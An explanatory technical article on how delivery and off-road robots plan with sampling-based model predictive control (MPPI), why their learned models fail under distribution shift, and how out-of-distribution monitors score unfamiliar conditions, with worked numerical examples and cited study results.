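# Safe robot navigation under distribution shift: sampling-based model predictive control with out-of-distribution detection

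## What a navigating robot must predict, and how distribution shift breaks the predictions

Robot navigation means getting a machine from one place to another without hitting anything or getting stuck. Many mobile robots do this with an onboard program that predicts the results of different ways of moving over the next few seconds, rates each one, and steers towards the best-rated ones. The predictions rely on models fitted to data, such as a neural network that estimates from a camera image how well the wheels will grip. These models tend to work in conditions like those in their training data (in-distribution) but can fail badly in others (out-of-distribution, or OOD). A difference between the training data and the data a model meets in use is called a distribution shift. Some robots therefore carry a monitor, a second program that scores how unfamiliar the current conditions are and raises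 an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Sidewalk delivery robots, small vehicles that bring food and parcels to the door, are a convenient example. DoorDash and Uber Eats have launched such services in Los Angeles, Miami and Jersey City, according to *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2025).

### One turn of the control cycle

A delivery robot moving along a block takes readings from its cameras, laser scanner and wheel sensors. Perception software turns the readings into a map of the pavement, kerb, grass and people, and a forecasting model adds where each person will probably be over the next few seconds. The planner compares ways of moving through this predicted scene and chooses a speed and a turning rate, which low-level controllers convert into motor commands. The cycle repeats a fraction of a second later. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance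 of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, calls the stages of this cycle sense, understand, decide and act.

The planner's part needs some vocabulary. The state is the set of numbers that describe the robot's situation, at its simplest a position (x, y) and a heading θ. An action is a command, here a forward speed v and a turning rate ω. The dynamics model is a function that gives the next state from the current state and an action. Cai, Ancha and colleagues (2023), in *EVORA*, a system for off-road driving, use a compact one that suits both legged robots and robots that steer by driving their left and right wheels at different speeds. With a time step Δ and the heading measured from the x axis, it reads:

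next x = x + Δ · ψ₁ · v · cos θ

next y = y + Δ · ψ₁ · v · sin θ

next θ = θ + Δ · ψ₂ · ω

ψ₁ and ψ₂ represent traction, the ratio of the robot's actual speed to its commanded speed. A value of 1 means no slip, and 0 means the wheels spin without moving the robot. Running a sequence of candidate actions through these equations produces one simulated trajectory, called a rollout.

The cost is a number used to rank rollouts. In EVORA, it is essentially the time taken to reach the goal. Each step adds Δ until the robot arrives, and if a rollout ends short of the goal, the cost also includes the remaining distance divided by a default speed. A delivery robot would also need a heavy penalty for touching a person or an obstacle.

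A planner that compares routes correctly can still choose the slower one if its model predicts the wrong traction. In an invented example, the goal is 8 m away across a lawn and 10 m away by the pavement, and the robot commands 1 m/s on either route. If the model predicts full traction everywhere, the predicted times are 8 seconds for the lawn and 10 for the pavement, so the planner chooses the lawn. If wet grass actually halves the robot's speed, the lawn takes 16 seconds.

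After choosing a plan, the robot carries out only the first action, takes new readings and plans again. This is model predictive control (MPC). One common version, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), averages many sampled action sequences, giving more weight to those with better predicted outcomes. Replanning corrects some errors because each cycle starts from the robot's actual position, but it does little about a model that is wrong in the same way every time. For example, a robot that overestimates the grip of wet grass will do so again at the next step, when it is further into the lawn.

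### What counts as a shift

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) gives a standard definition of distribution shift. A model learns from pairs of an input x and an answer y, such as a picture of a patch of ground and the traction there. The training pairs come from a probability distribution P_train, and the pairs the robot meets later come from a distribution P_test. A distribution shift occurs when P_train and P_test differ.

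Often only part of the distribution changes. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but the relation p(y | x) between input and answer stays the same. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. The trees it must recognize are the same, but they look different in the images. In a concept shift, the relation itself changes. For example, when the drone's motors wear out, the same command no longer produces the same motion. A program that compares new images with the training images has a fair chance of detecting nightfall, but worn motors don't change how the images or commands look. Sinha and colleagues note that most methods for detecting anomalous inputs apply only to covariate shift.

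Hodge and colleagues list several ordinary causes of covariate shift: faults such as a blurred camera or a loose sensor mounting; more rain or fog than the designers expected; gaps in the data where collection was too costly or too dangerous; and use in a place the system was never meant for, like an American car on British roads. A model can also fail when its environment hasn't changed. For example, a sign detector may miss a traffic sign that appears in only a handful of its training images, even on the roads it was built for. There is no agreed definition of what makes an input OOD, and the term covers both a change in the population of inputs and a single input about which the model has learned too little.

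### Four ways in for a delivery robot

The most obvious change is in how the ground looks. To train a traction model, Cai and colleagues manually drove a wheeled robot over grass, dirt, mulch and other vegetation, for ten minutes in one of their data collections, and recorded its commanded and achieved speeds. The model then predicted traction from the type and height of the terrain. Ten minutes of driving covers a few surfaces in one season and one kind of weather. The model would not have learned from examples of fallen leaves, a metal ramp or a low evening sun.

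Distribution shift can also affect how the robot moves, even when its camera works perfectly. In *Inertial Steering and Motion Prediction of Tracked Vehicles on Low-Adherence Surfaces*, Turgeon-Roy, Ounally and colleagues (2026) drove a tracked vehicle with a trailer over 3.4 km of grass, with a friction coefficient of 0.6, and 1.5 km of ice, with a coefficient of 0.1. They compared a simple model that ignores slip with a fuller one that includes mass and friction. On grass, the simple model predicted position and heading better at every horizon up to five seconds. On ice, it predicted position poorly and the fuller model did significantly better, though beyond five seconds neither kept its position error under 5 m. The small rink also forced more turning at higher average speed, which somewhat confounds the comparison because slip depends on how the robot drives as well as on the surface.

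In *DRIVE Through the Unpredictability*, Samson, Larrivée-Hardy and colleagues (2025) also separate the internal causes of slip (speed, weight, steering geometry, abrupt commands) from the external ones (slope, roughness, hardness and friction of the ground). They tested two wheeled robots, weighing 75 kg and 470 kg, on asphalt, grass, gravel, ice, mud and sand. On-board sensors cannot directly measure the interaction between wheel and ground. Drawing on earlier work, Samson and colleagues warn that even a small change in the ground since calibration can make a motion model diverge unless its parameters are continually updated.

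A robot must also predict how people will move. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated a robot among 20 pedestrians in a 12 m by 12 m space and changed how the pedestrians moved. The figures below show the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal, for an MPC planner and for a policy that learned to navigate by trial and error in the standard setting.

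| Pedestrians | MPC planner | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard setting | 73.76% | 92.67% |
| One in five can move at up to 2 m/s | 49.76% | 74.19% |
| Tight groups | 69.12% | 71.07% |
| A different rule of motion ("social force") | 89.76% | 95.68% |

Rushing pedestrians cost the learned policy some 18 percentage points. The last row goes the other way, which turns out to be important.

The remaining way distribution shift can enter is through layout, such as kerbs, bends, ramps and crossings. *SidewalkBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested nine visual navigation models on simulated sidewalks. On short straight blocks without pedestrians, in computer-generated scenes, ViNT, a model with broad general training, completed 15.4% of the route. MIMIC, trained on only 50 hours of data, all from sidewalks, completed 77.9%. The two models also differ in architecture, so training data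 may not explain the whole gap, but across the nine models sidewalk data was associated with better results. OpenPilot, the best performer on long routes, was trained on 1,000 hours of sidewalk data and still failed 0.68 times per 100 m, which Liu and colleagues calculate as 13.6 human takeovers on a typical 2 km delivery run. Some of these failures are surely ordinary errors on ordinary sidewalks rather than effects of distribution shift.

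### Two kinds of not knowing

Suppose the robot's traction model was trained on plenty of grass. Two patches look the same to the camera, but one has firm soil under the grass and the other has mud. The robot keeps 90% of its commanded speed on firm patches and 20% on muddy ones, and the two kinds are equally common. A model that predicts the average, 55%, is wrong for both. More driving on grass would give a more precise estimate of the odds, but the robot still couldn't tell which patch is which. Uncertainty that more data does not remove is called aleatoric.

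The robot may next reach vegetation as tall as itself, unlike anything in its training data. The stems might part easily or stop the wheels. The network will still output a traction estimate, but no relevant data supports it. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and which more data would reduce. The pavement tests seem to include an example. FlowPilot, another of the sidewalk models, succeeded on 13.6% of simulated crosswalks with pedestrians. After Liu and colleagues trained it further on synthetic crossings, it succeeded on 69.0%, and its success rate in a small real-world trial rose from 0% to 40%.

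A planner can weigh the time saved by crossing the look-alike grass against the chance of getting stuck, because it has a usable estimate of that chance. It has no usable estimate for the tall vegetation, so the sensible options are to go around, slow down or get help. Authors use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" differently. Hodge and colleagues pair aleatoric uncertainty with covariate shift, which fits poorly with the usage in EVORA. A vision model that fails at night because it was trained without night images would improve if it had some, so its uncertainty is epistemic.

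### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

A system can meet OOD inputs and still operate safely. Hodge and colleagues make this point in criticizing researchers who treated OOD inputs as unsafe when judging how safely their detectors would operate. The social-force pedestrians in the table were as OOD for the learned policy as the rushing ones, yet eight of the nine methods that Yao and colleagues tested did better with the social-force pedestrians than in the standard setting.

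Individual encounters can work the same way. *Learning When to Adapt* (Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues, 2026) considers a forecast in which a pedestrian walks straight on, ignoring the robot. If the pedestrian steps aside instead, the forecast is wrong, but the robot has more room than before. A robot that widens its safety margin whenever a prediction fails will then back away from the pedestrian, even though it has more room.

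The importance of a distribution shift depends on its effect on the task. Sinha and colleagues compare a drone that fails to detect a distant bird of an unknown breed with one that fails to detect a nearby tree. The bird may be less familiar, but missing it is much less likely to cause a crash. *RoboMD* (2024), a study of the weak points of robot policies, points out that many failures also happen on inputs well within the training distribution. The muddy patch of familiar grass is an example. A monitor that scores only unfamiliarity will therefore raise some needless alarms and miss some accidents, even if it measures unfamiliarity accurately.

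How long errors last also matters. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses one frame in ten. If the misses are random, the chance of five in a row is one in 100,000, and the robot can fill in a single missed frame from the frames on either side. If the detector instead works by day and fails in the dark, with the same average, every night-time delivery will bring long runs of misses. Machine-learning tests usually treat inputs as independent draws, but a robot gets the same kind of weather and light for a whole trip, so its errors arrive together. Sinha and colleagues regard telling sporadic errors from consistent ones as an open research problem. Lasting changes also differ in speed. Hodge and colleagues mention a lighting failure in a warehouse, which is instant, and the growth of crops around a farm robot, which takes weeks and may never produce a single frame unusual enough to trigger an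 alarm.

### From a warning to a safer robot

After an alarm, the robot must still choose an action. Stopping is reasonable on an empty pavement but a poor choice in the middle of a crosswalk. Caution can also lengthen the robot's path when nothing is wrong. Santjoko and colleagues took a navigation policy trained among simulated people who never yield and added a component that adjusts to whether nearby people yield. The adjustable version took paths 16.7% shorter than the cautious original, averaged over five kinds of crowd. It also succeeded 14.88 percentage points more often than a policy trained only among people who yield.

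The robot's choices also alter what it encounters next. Sinha and colleagues describe a drone that learns how others react to it while flying slowly, then relies on what it learned to fly aggressively, and this change in flying style creates a new shift. Similarly, a monitor that sends a delivery robot off the grass changes which surfaces and pedestrians the robot encounters. Scoring a detector on recorded images doesn't capture these effects. Measuring them requires a closed-loop test, in which the robot's actions affect what it observes next. The test should compare the same planner with and without a monitor to measure whether the monitor reduces collisions and breakdowns, how much it slows the robot, and how many fewer deliveries the robot completes.

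## How sampling-based model predictive control chooses an action

A planner that compares rollouts cannot simulate every action sequence, so it needs a way to choose which ones to simulate. With ten speeds and ten turning rates available at each step, a 56-step plan has 10^112 possible versions. MPPI simulates a random selection, often about a thousand, and blends them into one plan. In *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017) built on their earlier papers to set out the form of MPPI that robots commonly use today. They tested it on a one-fifth-scale car racing around a dirt track.

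### One planning cycle

Each cycle starts with the plan from the previous one, a list of H actions u₀, u₁ and so on, where H is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. The planner then works through these steps:

1. Drop the action that the robot has just carried out, move the others forward one place, and fill the empty last place, for example with zeros.
2. Draw K sequences of random noise, ε₁ to ε_K, and add each of them to the plan. This gives K candidate action sequences scattered around the old plan. The noise is usually Gaussian, so small changes are common and large ones rare.
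3. Run each candidate through the dynamics model for H steps, starting from the robot's current state.
4. Add up the costs along each rollout, including a final charge that depends on where it ends. The total for candidate k is S_k.
5. Give each candidate a weight that falls exponentially with its cost.
6. Average the noise sequences using these weights, and add the result to the plan.
7. Carry out the first action of the new plan and start again.

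The formula for the weights is:

w_k = exp(−(S_k − S_min) / λ) / Σ_j exp(−(S_j − S_min) / λ)

Here S_min is the lowest of the K costs, λ is a positive number that the designer chooses, and the sum in the denominator makes the weights add up to 1. Subtracting S_min multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so it doesn't change the weights. Without the subtraction, large costs would make exp(−S/λ) so small that a computer rounds it to zero, and the formula could divide zero by zero.

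Williams and colleagues clip each sampled command to what the motors can do, add a small penalty for large commands, and smooth the averaged plan so that the steering doesn't chatter. They also centre fewer than one in a hundred samples on zero rather than on the old plan. If a bump throws the car so far off course that the old plan is useless, the planner can restart from these samples.

### A worked example

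Suppose the planner draws only three candidates. They change the first turning rate by −0.2, +0.1 and +0.4 rad/s, where negative values turn right, and their rollouts cost 10, 12 and 20. With λ = 2, the exponentials are exp(0) = 1, exp(−1) = 0.368 and exp(−5) = 0.007. These add up to 1.375, so the weights are about 0.727, 0.268 and 0.005. The average change is:

0.727 × (−0.2) + 0.268 × 0.1 + 0.005 × 0.4 ≈ −0.117 rad/s

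The robot turns right, but less sharply than in the cheapest rollout. None of the three rollouts tested this exact action.

The parameter λ, usually called the temperature, controls how strongly the planner favours cheap rollouts. The same three candidates give quite different results at other temperatures:

| λ | Weights | Average change (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.982, 0.018, 0.000 | −0.195 |
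| 2 | 0.727, 0.268, 0.005 | −0.117 |
| 20 | 0.398, 0.360, 0.242 | +0.053 |

At λ = 0.5, the planner chooses nearly the same action as the best candidate. At λ = 20, the weights are so even that the robot turns left, although the best candidate turned right.

Papers use different names for λ. Honda's (2025) tutorial and survey, *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, calls it the temperature. Williams and colleagues call it the inverse temperature, although they too divide the cost by it. *Towards Efficient MPPI Trajectory Generation with Unscented Guidance* (Mohamed, Xu and colleagues, 2023) does the same, and so describes picking only the best sample as MPPI with infinite temperature, which in Honda's terms is a temperature of zero. If a formula multiplies the cost by λ instead of dividing, a large value makes the planner more selective, so anyone comparing settings between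 papers has to check the formula.

### What the average estimates

The exponential weights come from a particular definition of a good plan. Let p(u) be the sampling distribution, the probability of drawing action sequence u, and S(u) its cost. Honda derives the "optimal control distribution":

p*(u) = (1/Z) · exp(−S(u)/λ) · p(u)

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Among all distributions over action sequences, p* minimizes the expected cost plus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p, which measures how much a distribution differs from p. The best plans are therefore low-cost and reasonably likely under the sampling distribution.

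The planner can't draw from p* directly because it doesn't know the cost of a sequence before simulating it. Instead, it draws from p and uses the weights to correct for the difference, a technique called importance sampling. Williams and colleagues show that, among Gaussians with a given fixed spread, the one closest to p* is centred on the mean of p*. The weighted average in step 6 estimates that mean.

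The planner can only find plans that its noise is likely to produce. If the old plan goes straight and the only clear route needs a hard turn for two seconds, almost no sample will include that turn. Researchers have trained networks to propose better samples, but basic MPPI adds Gaussian noise to the old plan regardless of where the robot is.

Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2026), in *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation–Maximization*, prove that under mild conditions each update raises the average of exp(−S/λ) over samples from the sampling distribution, until small changes to the distribution no longer help. The result may be the best plan near the old one rather than the best plan overall. The proof assumes an exact average, which would require infinitely many samples, and doesn't cover what happens as the robot moves and replans. Honda also notes that MPPI provides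 no formal guarantee of stability. Classical MPC can guarantee stability through carefully designed costs and constraints at the end of the horizon, but MPPI doesn't require these.

### Random shooting and the cross-entropy method

Random shooting, an older method, simulates K random input sequences and carries out the one with the lowest cost, ignoring the others. In the worked example, it would choose −0.2. Honda points out that the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs to choose.

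The cross-entropy method keeps the lowest-cost fraction of the samples, known as the elite, fits a new Gaussian to them, draws new samples from it, and repeats. Every elite sample counts equally in the fit. If the elite in the worked example were the best two candidates, the average change would be −0.05, even if the second candidate's cost were 19 instead of 12.

Williams and colleagues compared MPPI with a version of the cross-entropy method that averaged the best 20% of samples. Both planners used the same cost function and neural network dynamics model. The table shows the share of laps completed without a failure, excluding laps spoiled by other causes, such as a lost GPS signal.

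| Target speed and direction | MPPI | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s, either direction | 100% | 100% |
| 8.5 m/s, counter-clockwise | 100% | 91.20% |
| 8.5 m/s, clockwise | 100% | 85.42% |
| 11 m/s, counter-clockwise | 100% | 66.32% |
| 11 m/s, clockwise | 76.00% | under 50% |

The cross-entropy laps were faster, averaging 8.42 seconds against 9.27 counter-clockwise at the highest target speed. But the best fifth of the samples could include some that left the track, and the method gave these the same weight as the rest. The test covers only a version with fixed noise. Cross-entropy planners normally narrow their noise as they settle on a plan, but Williams and colleagues avoided this because a narrow search adapts poorly when the surroundings keep changing.

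### Why it suits mobile robots

Many planners improve a plan by following the gradient, the slope of the cost with respect to each action. This works badly when the cost jumps, as it does at the edge of an obstacle, where moving a centimetre can cause a collision. MPPI uses only the cost of each rollout, so its designer can combine a collision penalty, a travel time and a preference for driving forwards without having to make the total smooth. The dynamics model can be a neural network, a physics simulator or a few geometric equations.

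The rollouts also don't depend on each other, so a computer can run them in parallel. Williams and colleagues used a graphics processor (GPU) on the car. Simulating 1,200 rollouts of 2.5 seconds each, 40 times a second, takes about 4.8 million evaluations of the dynamics model per second. They caution that the method suits vehicles partly because vehicles are mostly stable. In a highly unstable system, few random action sequences produce useful trajectories.

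Nav2, the open-source navigation software for the Robot Operating System, includes an MPPI controller that runs without a GPU. According to the guide to Nav2's *Model Predictive Path Integral Controller*, the default is 1,000 samples of 56 steps, each 0.05 seconds long, with a temperature of 0.3. The controller therefore plans 2.8 seconds ahead, or 1.4 m at the default top speed of 0.5 m/s. In *On Use of Nav2 MPPI Controller*, Macenski recommends either 1,000 samples at 50 cycles a second or 2,000 at 30.

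Nav2 builds the cost from separate scoring functions called critics. The example configuration has eight, including ones for distance to the goal, closeness to obstacles and progress along a route that another planner has drawn on the map. The critics need careful balancing. According to Nav2's documentation, if the penalty for being near obstacles is too strong compared with the reward for progress, a robot in open space may stay where it is rather than go near an obstacle.

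### Failures with an accurate model

Even a perfect dynamics model would not make this procedure safe, because MPPI penalizes collisions instead of forbidding them. Nav2's example configuration adds 1,000,000 to the cost of a rollout that collides, and so does *Model Predictive Path Integral Control for Agile Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024), a study of drone flight. With a penalty that large, a single collision-free sample among a thousand receives practically all the weight, so the penalty usually has the same effect as a ban. If a car is already touching a barrier, a penalty also lets the controller compare ways of moving away, whereas a strict ban would reject them all.

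Williams and colleagues give leaving the track a penalty of 10,000, reduced by 10% for each step into the future. At 40 steps a second, the penalty is about 1,200 half a second ahead and about 2 at the end of the two-second horizon, before applying the weight on the track term. Without this reduction, the planner worked in simulation with perfect dynamics but failed on the real car, because a strong bump could push nearly all the sampled trajectories off the track, and the planner became unstable when it rejected most of them.

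The weights depend only on the differences in cost between samples, so they are the same whether all the samples are good or all are bad. Adding a collision penalty of 1,000,000 to each of the three costs in the worked example raises S_min by the same amount. The differences remain 0, 2 and 10, and the robot still turns right by 0.117 rad/s, even though every sampled trajectory leads to a collision. Mohamed and colleagues warn that MPPI can produce an unusable plan in this way when its samples all fall in a high-cost region. Nav2 has a separate safeguard. If the planner finds no feasible trajectory, it resets and tries again, once by default, before reporting a failure.

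The problem is more likely in cluttered spaces, because fewer random sequences fit through narrow gaps. *C-Free-Uniform* (Cao, Moorthy and colleagues, 2025) reports that standard MPPI with 4,096 samples, more than Nav2 uses, succeeded in 33.0% of difficult navigation tasks among obstacles. A version whose sampling took the local map into account succeeded 57.4% of the time. Cao and colleagues attribute the standard method's poor performance to its reliance on its previous plan, which leaves it stuck when that plan is poor.

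Averaging can also turn good candidates into a bad plan. Suppose a bollard stands directly ahead, and half the candidates pass it on the left, turning at +0.4 rad/s, and half pass it on the right, turning at −0.4 rad/s. All score equally and none collides, but their average turn rate is zero, so the robot drives straight at the bollard. The collision penalty can't prevent this because it applies only to the sampled candidates, not to their average. Nav2 therefore checks the final averaged trajectory for collisions up to two seconds ahead.

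Wang and colleagues reproduced the problem with a simulated car driving among obstacles at constant speed. With one update per action, ordinary MPPI rejected 56.11% of its samples, while a version that draws from a mixture of two Gaussians, to keep left and right options separate, rejected 50.85%. With five updates per action, the difference disappeared (45.65% against 46.11%). These are percentages of rejected samples, not crashes, and they suggest that in most situations the samples soon settle on one side. This can make it harder to respond when an obstacle changes. In another test, both planners began to favour passing an obstacle on the right, and then the obstacle grew. The mixture still had some samples on the left and switched to that side, but ordinary MPPI had all its samples on the right and struggled to change sides.

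A short horizon can also trap the robot. For example, a delivery robot might enter a 3 m deep recess between two parked vans, with its goal on the far side. It has to reverse out to get round, but with Nav2's default settings it plans only 1.4 m ahead. Every rollout that reverses ends further from the goal, and none is long enough to include the later progress towards it. The best-scoring plan is therefore to stay near the far end of the recess.

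How often this happens depends on the surroundings and the rest of the system. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control for Agile Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* describes simulated flights in which the drone retreated from a dead end. *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers* (2023), a survey by people who maintain this kind of software, reports that MPPI rarely needs a separate recovery routine to get unstuck. Nav2 also follows a route drawn on a larger map, which would normally avoid the recess if the vans are on the map. A longer horizon helps but takes more computing, and *Toward Single-Step MPPI via Differentiable Predictive Control* (2026) notes that sampling can become computationally demanding over long horizons. The horizon also shouldn't extend past the edge of the robot's local map. In Nav2's example, a robot that looks three seconds ahead at 0.5 m/s needs a map reaching at least 1.5 m in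 every direction.

### Searching for the model's mistakes

All of these failures can occur even when every rollout is correct. A learned model adds another, because some of its rollouts are wrong and the planner favours rollouts with a low predicted cost. The prediction may be low because the route is good, or because the model underestimates the cost. A planner's tendency to pick rollouts with underestimated costs is usually called model exploitation. *Planning as Descent* (2025) states that powerful optimizers can exploit small modelling errors and produce plans that are physically implausible or brittle.

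For example, suppose 1,000 candidates all have a true cost of 20, and the model's errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 2. The predictions are correct on average, but the lowest will typically be about 13.5. Random shooting would choose that candidate and underestimate its cost by 6.5. MPPI with temperature λ = 2 spreads its weight over many candidates, and their weighted average prediction is about 18, which is too low by about 2. Lowering the temperature moves this error back towards 6.5.

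Averaging helps a robot on uneven ground less than this suggests, because all the rollouts that cross the same patch depend on the same traction estimate. One error can make a whole group of them look better than they are. In the wet lawn example, the model predicts 8 seconds by the grass and 10 by the pavement. With one rollout on each route and λ = 2, the lawn gets 73% of the weight. With the correct traction, the times are 16 and 10 seconds, and the lawn would get 5%.

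Overly pessimistic predictions do less harm than overly optimistic ones, but they are harder to discover. If the model underestimates the grip on a gravel path, the robot takes a detour and loses some time. Because it avoids the gravel, it never collects the data that would correct the model. Over many trips, the robot will drive disproportionately often over ground where the model is too optimistic. The average error on recorded test data can therefore understate the error on the routes the planner chooses.

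*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper from the University of Edinburgh and Stanford University, calls a model exploitable if some policy A has a higher value than some policy B in reality but a lower value under the model. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is its expected total reward. Exploitability is different from ordinary inaccuracy. A model that underestimates every route by 20 seconds is very inaccurate, but this doesn't affect MPPI because subtracting S_min cancels the error. If a model correctly predicts 10 seconds for the pavement but predicts 9 for the lawn when the truth is 11, it is off by only 2 seconds on one route, yet that error reverses the choice.

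The paper proves that when the set of policies is large enough, any model that ranks them differently from reality will put some pair in the wrong order, unless it treats them all as equal. Restricting the planner to a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee safety either. These results show that a reversed pair exists, but not that a planner will find it or that the mistake will be serious. The paper also relaxes the definition of exploitation to include a tolerance, and derives a "safe horizon", a planning length within which exploitation in this weaker sense cannot occur.

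Experiments clearly show that model errors cause failures, but it is harder to show that the planner's search makes the errors worse. The clearest case is the racing car. With the neural network model, MPPI failed only when driving clockwise at 11 m/s. Williams and colleagues traced the failures to a systematic error in the model. It predicted that the car would turn more sharply than its steering called for (oversteer), but the real car turned less sharply (understeer) and ran wide in the corners. The planner was therefore relying on cornering that the car could not do. They had trained the model on 30 minutes of human driving, split evenly between the two directions, but the driver reacted slightly differently in each, and the model was less accurate clockwise. The planner still completed 76% of these laps because it replanned from the car's actual position 40 times a second.

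*Online Adaptation of Terrain-Aware Dynamics for Planning in Unstructured Environments* (2025), a paper on off-road navigation, also describes MPPI as highly sensitive to the accuracy of its model, because an inaccurate model makes it score every candidate action sequence under wrong assumptions. *ProTrav* (2026) tested MPPI near simulated cliffs, where the robot's terrain estimates were unreliable. In one configuration, plain MPPI succeeded in 20% of runs, while a version that penalized uncertain terrain succeeded in 80%. In another, plain MPPI never succeeded. These rates come from few runs, apparently ten per configuration, but the gap in the first configuration is large.

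Two studies measured over-optimism directly, by comparing the return (total reward) that a planner predicted with the return it then received. Both used world models, which learn from data to predict the results of actions. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that every planner it tested, including the sampling-based ones, overestimated the return, by 2.05 to 2.19 with a horizon of 10 steps and by 2.41 to 2.56 with 30 steps. Exploitation may not be the main cause, because the estimate of rewards beyond the horizon was deliberately biased towards good outcomes and the different planners overestimated by nearly the same amount. The 10-step figures also pool more models than the 30-step figures, so the increase may not be due to the longer horizon alone.

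*Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and received returns when its gradient-based planner was tested on swinging up a simulated two-link pendulum. The paper suggests that a short horizon and replanning at every step kept the errors small. It shows this comparison only for a task on which the model had been trained, so it is weak evidence about a robot in unfamiliar surroundings. Model errors harm planning most where they are large, and they tend to be largest far from the training data.

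More samples, wider noise and a longer horizon all help the planner find a gap between obstacles or a way out of a dead end, but they also take it further from the actions and places in the training data. *Back on Track* (2026), which plans with the cross-entropy method, notes that candidates must vary enough to include a correction, but that implausible actions push the model off its training distribution and produce errors that the planner can exploit. It therefore samples around the action that an existing policy recommends. In the invented example, raising the number of candidates from 1,000 to 10,000 would lower the best predicted cost from about 13.5 to about 12.3, while the true cost would stay at 20.

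## How a monitor scores unfamiliar conditions and decides to raise an alarm

The planner's search can favour actions that look good because of the model's errors, which tend to be largest far from the training data. A monitor warns of unfamiliar conditions by comparing a score with a threshold.

Some scores use only a model's inputs, such as camera features or a candidate action. A planner can compute these before the robot moves, even for ground the robot hasn't reached yet. Other scores measure the gap between a model's prediction and the actual outcome. These can be computed only after the outcome, but they can detect changes that leave the inputs looking normal, such as worn motors.

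### Distance from the average

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a reading lies from the average of the training data, allowing for how much each quantity normally varies and which quantities rise and fall together. The input x is a list of numbers, such as sensor readings or features from inside a neural network. The designer calculates the mean μ of the training data and their covariance matrix Σ, which records the spreads and correlations. The squared distance is:

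D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Suppose a delivery robot records its speed and its motor current. On familiar ground, the speed averages 1.0 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the current averages 4.0 A with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their correlation is 0.8, because driving faster usually takes more current. If z₁ and z₂ are the numbers of standard deviations from the two averages, the formula becomes:

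D² = (z₁² − 2 × 0.8 × z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − 0.8²)

A reading of 1.3 m/s and 4.75 A is 1.5 standard deviations above average in both speed and current, and D² is 0.9 / 0.36 = 2.5. In a reading of 0.7 m/s and 4.75 A, the speed is instead 1.5 standard deviations below average, and D² is 8.1 / 0.36 = 22.5. Neither that speed nor that current is unusual by itself, but a slow robot that draws a lot of current may be stuck in mud. If familiar readings follow a Gaussian distribution, about 29% of them score 2.5 or more, and only about one in 77,000 scores 22.5 or more.

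The score takes almost no computation, but it treats the training data as one oval cloud. If a robot has trained only on smooth pavement and rough cobbles, a surface halfway between them looks average, although the robot has never driven on one. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a test suite for OOD detectors, point out another weakness. If a fault delays the sensor readings by a few steps, each reading is still normal, so a score based on single readings doesn't change.

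### Density under a normalizing flow

A density model doesn't need to assume a single oval. It estimates how thickly the training data lie around each possible input, and the monitor treats thinly populated regions as unfamiliar. A normalizing flow is a neural network that learns such a density. It converts an input x into z = f(x) by invertible steps, and training adjusts the steps until z follows a simple distribution p_Z, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the original input:

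log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f, and the size of its determinant shows how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. For example, if x is a single number and f halves it, each interval of z covers an interval of x twice as wide, so the density of x is half that of z. The monitor uses −log p(x) as its score. Calculating each score requires a pass through the whole network, and designers choose steps whose determinants are quick to calculate. EVORA, the off-road driving system, uses a density of this kind to score how familiar terrain is.

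A high density doesn't guarantee that an input is familiar. If z has 100 components, each contributes 1 on average to its squared length, so nearly all training inputs have a squared length near 100. Ignoring the determinant, the density at z = 0 is e⁵⁰ times higher than at these typical points, yet practically no training input lies there. A nearly featureless camera image might map close to z = 0, and a monitor that flags only low densities would rate it as extremely familiar. Also raising an alarm for unusually high densities partly solves this problem.

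### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of M models that developers train on the same task, with different random starting weights or different samples of the data. The training examples pull the models towards the same answers. Far from those examples, nothing makes them agree, so the spread of their predictions is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. If model m predicts ŝ_m and the average prediction is s̄, a common score is the variance:

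score = (1/M) Σ_m ‖ŝ_m − s̄‖²

Suppose three traction models predict 0.54, 0.55 and 0.56 for the look-alike patches of firm and muddy grass, a variance below 0.0001. For the tall vegetation, which is absent from their training data, they predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a variance of 0.06. As intended, the score rises with missing data but not with ordinary randomness, so it gives no warning of the mud.

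An ensemble of M models takes about M times as much computing as one model, both to train and to run. Its members share their training data and usually their design, so they can all make the same wrong prediction. The score also doesn't compare the predictions with what happened, so if a motor wears out, the predictions may stay close together while the robot drifts away from all of them.

### Random network distillation

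Random network distillation (RND) gives a similar signal with two networks. The first, g, has random weights that never change, so its outputs have no meaning. The second, f, learns to reproduce those outputs on the training inputs. The score is the error of the copy:

score = ‖f(x) − g(x)‖

In random network distillation (RND), the trained network copies a fixed random network well near the training inputs and usually poorly elsewhere. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that, for infinitely wide networks of the same design, the expected squared copying error equals the variance of an ensemble's predictions, up to a constant factor. This gives a theoretical reason to treat the error as uncertainty. In both methods, the networks start with random differences, which training removes near the training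 data but not elsewhere. In the infinite-width limit, an RND model with K outputs behaves like an ensemble of K + 1 networks.

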